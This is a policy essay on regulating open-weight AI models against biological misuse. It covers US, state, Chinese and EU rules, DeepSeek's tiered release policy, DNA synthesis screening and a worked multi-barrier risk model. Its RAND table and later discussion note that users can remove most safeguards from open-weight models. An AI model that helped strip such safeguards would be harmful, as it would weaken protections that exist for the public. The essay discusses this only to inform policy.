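In June 2026, Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before release. The White House showed companies the details on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which cites US media reports, the review covers closed American models with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and companies submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt for now but may have to be reviewed if their abilities improve enough. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House has no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check how it defines the most advanced abilities.

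Starting with closed models is defensible in cybersecurity, where the best ones are still several months ahead of open models. But the government can ask a closed model's developer to fix a problem after release, whereas problems in an open model need to be caught before release. The review also selects models by their cybersecurity abilities, so a model that was average at hacking but unusually good at virology might never be reviewed, even if it were closed.

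MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that companies should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish a model's weights. He wants Congress to include open models in any permanent, mandatory programme. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* concludes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for requiring pre-release reviews, outside audits or incident reports, or for stopping a deployment.

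American officials have been more willing to discuss restrictions on Chinese models. In November 2026, the administration was considering requiring US companies to publicly disclose their use of these models, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Officials hoped that this would discourage use without a ban. The Treasury secretary had said in July that Chinese companies could face sanctions if they stole intellectual property through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put any developers of Chinese models on its export blacklist over these allegations.

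These proposals mostly concern economic dependence and copied technology. A disclosure rule might lead a company that uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service to switch models to avoid bad publicity, but it would have no effect on someone secretly using Qwen to plan an attack.

### State laws in California and New York

California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Publishing weights counts as deployment under the law, because the definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One such risk is that a model's expert-level help with a CBRN weapon contributes to more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Smaller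 developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties.

All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But the law doesn't let officials stop a release because they disagree with the developer's assessment. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, so developers can make a version of the marginal-risk argument.

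The thresholds exclude many important open models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, covers similar developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports could help other developers avoid the same mistake, but they are less useful for open weights because the developer may not learn of an incident until the police or a journalist does.

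### China regulates services more than weights

China's binding rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether they use open or closed models. The rules exempt research and development that doesn't involve such a service. A company that runs DeepSeek's model as a public chatbot there must comply, but posting the same weights on an American website does not by itself create such a service. The rules mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford says Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in cybersecurity or biology.

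Chinese standards experts have been paying more attention to severe risks. TC260, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body, has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. Carnegie describes version 2.0 as partly a response to the worldwide spread of open-source models. That version lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk, and warns that people can misuse open models.

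The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more attention to automated cyberattacks and self-improving AI. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* finds that version 3.0 still covers the catastrophic risks that worry US lawmakers, along with ideological security and supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls.

The framework is not a law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox of principles and countermeasures. But the framework can still affect companies, because officials use it to develop national standards, which then shape the rules for particular industries. China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A similar standard for publishing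 weights would be a much bigger change, since open release has helped Chinese companies win users abroad.

### What Chinese developers publish about their tests

Most Chinese developers have published little about safety testing. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Many of these models may be too weak to need a weapons test, so the share among the strongest models would be more informative. The Next Web reported that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although the company has worked with Concordia AI on a general framework for open-weight models.

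DeepSeek published a summary of its own AI risk management policy on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before publishing any model, the company will test it without the filters that protect its hosted service. The tests will cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These four areas closely match those in the EU's code, so European rules may have influenced the policy, though DeepSeek could also have drawn on the same research.

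DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three levels for each area.

| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models available anywhere | Committee approval and documented proof of an adequate safety margin |

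An ethics committee of at least seven people from management, safety, legal and other teams must approve publication at the two higher levels, and it can invite outside experts. This is an improvement for a developer that had published very little about weapons risks. Testing without the hosted filters is also the right approach for open weights.

But the levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could fall from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. The L1 safety tests could catch this if they use a fixed limit. DeepSeek also keeps the evidence of its safety margin in internal records, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

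### When the developer is in another country

A country can control what its own developers publish much more easily than what its residents download. If the United States banned the release of any model that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, the American developer Reflection would have to comply. But the Chinese developer Moonshot could publish an equally capable model in China, and an American could download it the same day. If China banned such releases and the United States did not, people in China could try to get the American model.

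The EU tries to reach foreign developers by regulating access to its market. Its rules cover those that offer models there, and a company with European customers has good reason to obey. A developer with no staff, assets or sales in Europe has much less to lose, and it could also tell Europeans not to use its model. Meta's Llama 4 licence denies people and companies based in the EU the rights to its multimodal models, but the files work equally well there.

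Domestic rules still have some value because few companies can train the most capable models, and most of the leading companies are in the United States or China. Stopping one release may delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability by several months. Defenders would have to use that time well, since a rival could then release a model with the same ability.

### Testing every sufficiently capable model

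The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models, and would let only verified users access some of the most dangerous ones. They want government AI safety institutes to develop common tests and risk thresholds. The Belfer Center proposes that licensed private auditors check models against safety goals the government sets.

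With testing, most large open models could still be published, because regulators would not have to assume that all of them are dangerous. Testing would also deal with the unequal treatment in the US review. The signatories of the July 2026 letter oppose premature restrictions, but a quick test that most models pass would restrict much less than a ban.

One objection is that compulsory testing favours large companies, which can afford it. Governments could pay for the tests and exempt weak models, though it is difficult to tell which models are weak without testing them. Private auditors may also be lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them, so a regulator should assign the auditors or repeat some of their tests.

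A bigger difficulty is deciding what test result should stop a release. Models already beat experts on written biology tests, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices could not establish how much AI helped them. A regulator would have to set a limit before the evidence is clear and accept that the limit may block some harmless models. The tests should also cover altered versions of a model, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

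### Duties on hosts and repositories

Governments could instead regulate the companies that distribute models. A law could require hosting firms to check customers and monitor for dangerous biology requests, even when a foreign company trained the model. It could also require repositories to remove specific models after officials find them dangerous.

The EU has already questioned distributors about another kind of AI misuse. In December 2026, it banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent such apps from spreading. An app that advertises this function is fairly easy to recognise, but a repository such as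 Hugging Face can't tell from a model's name or description whether the model would help someone produce a virus, and it could not test millions of models to find out.

If a government laboratory or the original developer warned that a version of a model was dangerous, a repository could reasonably be responsible for removing it and looking for close copies. But people could still get the files elsewhere, including from repositories in other countries. A false warning could also lead a repository to remove useful research, so the uploader should be able to appeal.

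Checks by hosting firms would mainly affect people who lack the hardware to run a model themselves, so the checks would become less useful as smaller models improve. They would also reduce privacy for legitimate customers. That loss of privacy would be easier to justify if the checks applied only to models that had crossed a danger threshold in testing.

The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* proposes four classes of US action on Chinese open models. Most would begin only if the government concluded, for example after standardised evaluations, that the biological risk was unacceptable. This condition would prevent officials from using biosecurity as an excuse for ordinary trade restrictions. It would also require the government to test models as soon as they are released, since every week of delay gives people time to make more copies.

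### An agreement between governments

Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that cooperation is in both countries' interests. A pandemic would harm both, wherever the attacker lived and whoever had trained the model. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the strongest models without every government joining, because few countries have leading open developers.

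Past diplomacy gives little reason to expect a joint limit on publishing weights soon. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI without distinguishing the most advanced models from the rest, as Özcan and colleagues note. The United States and Britain did not sign. The United States and China also disagree about what counts as a danger, since China's safety framework treats American export controls as one. OhmyNews describes the US–China talks of late 2026 as starting to work on safety measures and verification, which is still far from agreeing to such a limit.

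An agreement would be easier to verify in one respect than most weapons agreements, because a country can't secretly publish a model to the whole world. But other governments would discover a violation only after people had begun downloading the files, and the developer's government might claim that somebody had leaked them. An agreement would therefore need to cover the weeks before publication. The two governments could begin by requiring their developers to run the same biological tests and by warning each other privately when a model failed. Neither would have to reveal its models' weights, though each would have to trust the other to report honestly.

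## Controls on materials, synthesis and detection

Nobody can recall a published model, and governments have only limited ways to stop the next release. Many people therefore want to rely more on physical barriers. An attacker with excellent advice still needs materials, somewhere to work and enough time to work unnoticed. Governments can act on all three, whichever model the attacker used. The protection this gives depends on who the attacker is and whether the controls exist yet.

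### RAND's four layers

In August 2026, RAND published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a plan for preventing a pandemic-scale biological attack. Steph Guerra led the team, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The plan's nine measures fall into four layers.

| Layer | Main measures | Whom it is most likely to stop | What publishing a model's weights changes |
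|---|---|---|---|
| Managing information | Model safeguards, managed access | Lone actors | Users can remove most safeguards |
| Denying materials | Screening of DNA and RNA orders | Lone actors and small groups | Nothing directly |
| Detecting misuse early | Real-time monitoring | Groups, and perhaps states | The developer can no longer see how people use the model |
| Response and attribution | Fast response, tracing the attacker | States | Nothing directly |

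Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. She thought early detection and attribution might do so. The entries for groups are inferences from what each kind of attacker needs. A small group usually has to buy its materials, while a state can produce its own. A larger project also takes longer and involves more people, so investigators have more chances to notice it.

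According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, states may gain relatively less from AI than other attackers because they already have experts, though a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big improvement to a hopeless one. Trained insiders are the hardest group to fit into the table because they already have permission to be in the laboratory.

Publishing weights therefore does the most damage to the layer that is best at stopping lone actors. Guerra's own team found the safeguards on open-weight models easy to remove. If untrained people can download a capable model, the other three layers have to compensate. Of those, only the second stops a lone actor before an attack without relying on someone to notice.

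### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Scientists often buy DNA instead of making it themselves. They send a supplier the sequence they want, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. At this point a design on a computer becomes a physical material, which is why biosecurity specialists want a check here. Screening has three parts:

1. **Customer checks.** The supplier establishes who the buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the order.
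2. **Order checks.** Software compares the sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to make the DNA.
3. **Records.** The supplier keeps details of the order so that investigators can trace it later.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally loses a sale. Gammack wants the government to make screening compulsory, partly because responsible companies now bear costs that their competitors can avoid. Suppliers also have to update their screening software as biological design models improve, and Microsoft's 2025 study was meant to help them do so.

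Most users of open models would never notice the screening of DNA orders, because they don't buy DNA. Even the great majority of biologists' orders are unrelated to dangerous organisms. Screening also restores a little of the monitoring lost when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a supplier can still notice a suspicious order.

### What is voluntary and what is binding

Gene synthesis companies began screening orders before governments asked them to. In 2002, American virologists made a virus from commercially available materials, which prompted private efforts to prevent misuse, and companies had screening software by the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many suppliers now follow a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body. Gammack calls the arrangement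 useful but "largely an honor system".

| Where | Position in late 2026 | Binding? | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federally funded life sciences | National policy of November 2026 | Yes, as a condition of funding, with full effect from October 2027 | Review at least every four years |
| US, everyone else | Health department guidance | No | Bills in both houses of Congress |
| UK | Guidance published in 2024 | No | Ministers are considering legislation |
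| EU | No EU-wide screening duty in force | No | The Commission's proposed Biotech Act |

The White House issued the new American policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, under the same May 2025 order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that approved software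 has not authorised.

A scientist who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers itself, which should be more reliable than letting them vouch for themselves. But the policy depends on federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It only "encourages" screening for all orders. A future president could also revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding from Congress.

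Outside federally funded research, American suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids have voluntary guidance from the health department. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that suppliers verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern and that all parties keep records of transfers.

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741 in January 2026, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. The bill would make screening a general duty by directing the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of which federal agencies have authority over biosecurity. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening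 Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers act as an attacker might.

A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills, cover every supplier and require binding rules within a year of enactment. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the time a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce them.

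Mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis would have unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require both. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories consider screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies give up little by supporting a rule that mostly burdens others. The manufacturers' support is more convincing because they would have to follow the rule themselves, although established suppliers might welcome requirements that smaller competitors struggle to meet.

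Britain was still deciding on safeguards in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that one option was to amend existing law to make suppliers check customers and report worrying orders to the authorities. The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law.

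Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign suppliers might adopt American screening standards to keep access to American customers. Screening still could not become close to universal without China, which has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article describes screening as a promising subject for talks because it is narrow and fairly easy to verify, and neither country would have to sacrifice a core interest.

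### Counting plutonium, chemicals and germs

Screening checks purchases. Nuclear controls go further, because inspectors also keep track of what countries already have. Chemical controls lie somewhere in between.

| | Fissile material | Chemical precursors | Biological agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries declare | Amounts of uranium and plutonium, and where they are | Plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts | Some laboratories and outbreaks, as voluntary reports |
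| Who inspects | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | No international inspectorate |
| Main difficulty | Some nuclear-armed states are outside the full system | Civilian industry uses many of the same chemicals | Living organisms multiply |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree to account for all their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They plan their work around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. This accounting is possible because fissile material is scarce, expensive to produce and doesn't multiply on its own. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they offer, and India, Pakistan and Israel never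 joined.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. The schedules include precursors, ingredients that could be used to make a weapon. OPCW inspectors visit declared plants to check that they are doing what their governments reported. They can't account for every kilogram of a chemical that factories use by the thousand tonnes, so their checks are less exact than the IAEA's. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member country, though none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

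Both systems mainly monitor governments. Stopping an individual requires national laws, such as licensing rules for dangerous chemicals and export controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin before the chemical convention took effect in 1997, so its attack does not show how well today's chemical controls work.

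The nuclear control system would not work for pathogens, because a small sample can be grown into a large one and inventories quickly become outdated. Many dangerous pathogens also occur in nature, and hospitals, vaccine factories and weapons programmes can use the same equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* adds that the convention predates current AI and is poorly suited to the problems AI raises.

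Governments restrict who can work with dangerous pathogens and where. The United States, for example, registers laboratories that hold certain pathogens and vets the staff who can reach them. Enforcing existing rules properly may be quicker than writing new ones. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* ranked proposed safeguards by feasibility and likely effect, and included enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment among its seven priorities. DNA screening, biology's closest equivalent to precursor controls, is still mostly voluntary.

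### Noticing an attack and tracing it

The last two of RAND's layers are meant for attempts that get past the others. According to the Belfer Center, public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. The center recommends that the United States expand monitoring of wastewater, which can reveal an infection before patients see a doctor, and of air. It also recommends wider use of metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for.

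A short delay in detecting an outbreak matters a great deal when the disease spreads quickly. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier is an eighth of the size. Isolation and contact tracing are far more practical with 100 cases than with 800.

Axios reports that RAND also treats preparedness as a deterrent. A government that expects its victim to contain an outbreak quickly has less reason to start one. If it also expects investigators to trace the attack, it has to consider retaliation. Guerra therefore thinks detection and attribution might work on states when model safeguards do not.

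Attribution has been slow in practice. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. In 1984, members of the Rajneesh movement contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers, and the truth emerged about a year later, after the movement's leader accused his former aides. Better laboratory methods have since made pathogens easier to trace, but investigators still have to connect them to a person.

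Deterrence also only works on attackers who care about the consequences. Someone who expects to die, or a cult that wants the world to end, may not. Against these attackers, early detection and fast treatment can reduce deaths but won't prevent the attempt.

### Three barriers and one tool

Guerra wants several layers because she assumes that attackers can get round any single one. An example with invented figures shows why this helps. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and each has to get past three barriers: planning, materials and laboratory work. If each barrier independently stops 80% of the people who reach it, 200 people get past the first, 40 past the second and eight past the third. Only 0.8% succeed, although each barrier alone would let through 20%.

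Now suppose a new AI model weakens some of the barriers, so that they stop only 60%.

| What changes | Planning stops | Materials stop | Laboratory work stops | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 8 |
| One barrier weakens | 60% | 80% | 80% | 16 |
| Two weaken | 60% | 80% | 60% | 32 |
| All three weaken | 60% | 60% | 60% | 64 |
| Two weaken, but governments strengthen the third | 60% | 95% | 60% | 8 |

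If a tool doubled the share of people who get past each of three stages, eight times as many attacks would succeed. A general tool that helps with every stage is therefore much more dangerous than a specialised tool that helps with one. A developer that tested each stage separately might find three moderate effects and miss the eightfold increase. The real effects may be much smaller, but the trial with 153 novices could not rule out a doubling for laboratory work, and it did not test planning or acquiring materials.

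The example is too optimistic because it treats the barriers as independent. In reality, a person with money, training and patience is more likely to get past all of them. At the extreme, the same 200 people would pass every barrier, and 20% of attempts would succeed instead of 0.8%. Trained insiders come closest to this case. Twice as many attempts would also mean twice as many successes, even if each barrier still stopped the same share of them.

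### Whether open models should wait

The last row of the table is the best argument that physical controls make open models tolerable. The model weakens planning and laboratory work as barriers, but a stronger control on materials brings the number of successes back to eight. This control works whether people use open models, closed models or no model, even if they have already downloaded the weights. It also leaves students, small companies and safety researchers free to use open models. ChinaTalk makes a similar case for screening, which places little burden on AI developers and doesn't depend on safeguards inside models. That matters for China, where many leading models are open.

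Others can draw the opposite conclusion from the same row, because the stronger control does not exist yet. The American screening policy will not take full effect until October 2027 and will not bind private buyers even then. Britain and the EU have no binding rules in force. The Belfer Center finds that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening. On this view, publishing a model that weakens several barriers is premature until governments have strengthened the others, because the developer cannot take the model back.

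The 95% figure is also invented. Known attempts at biological attacks are too rare for anyone to know what share screening would stop. To offset the model in the example, governments would have to cut the share of people who get past the materials barrier from one in five to one in twenty, and nobody has shown that they can.

Supporters of open release can answer that no control will be perfect, so a demand to wait could become a permanent ban. They can also point out that capable open models are already public, so governments need the physical controls whatever happens to the next release. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model would be the first with a particular dangerous ability to be available for anyone to download. It is also stronger for biology than for nuclear weapons, where inspectors have counted the essential material for decades.
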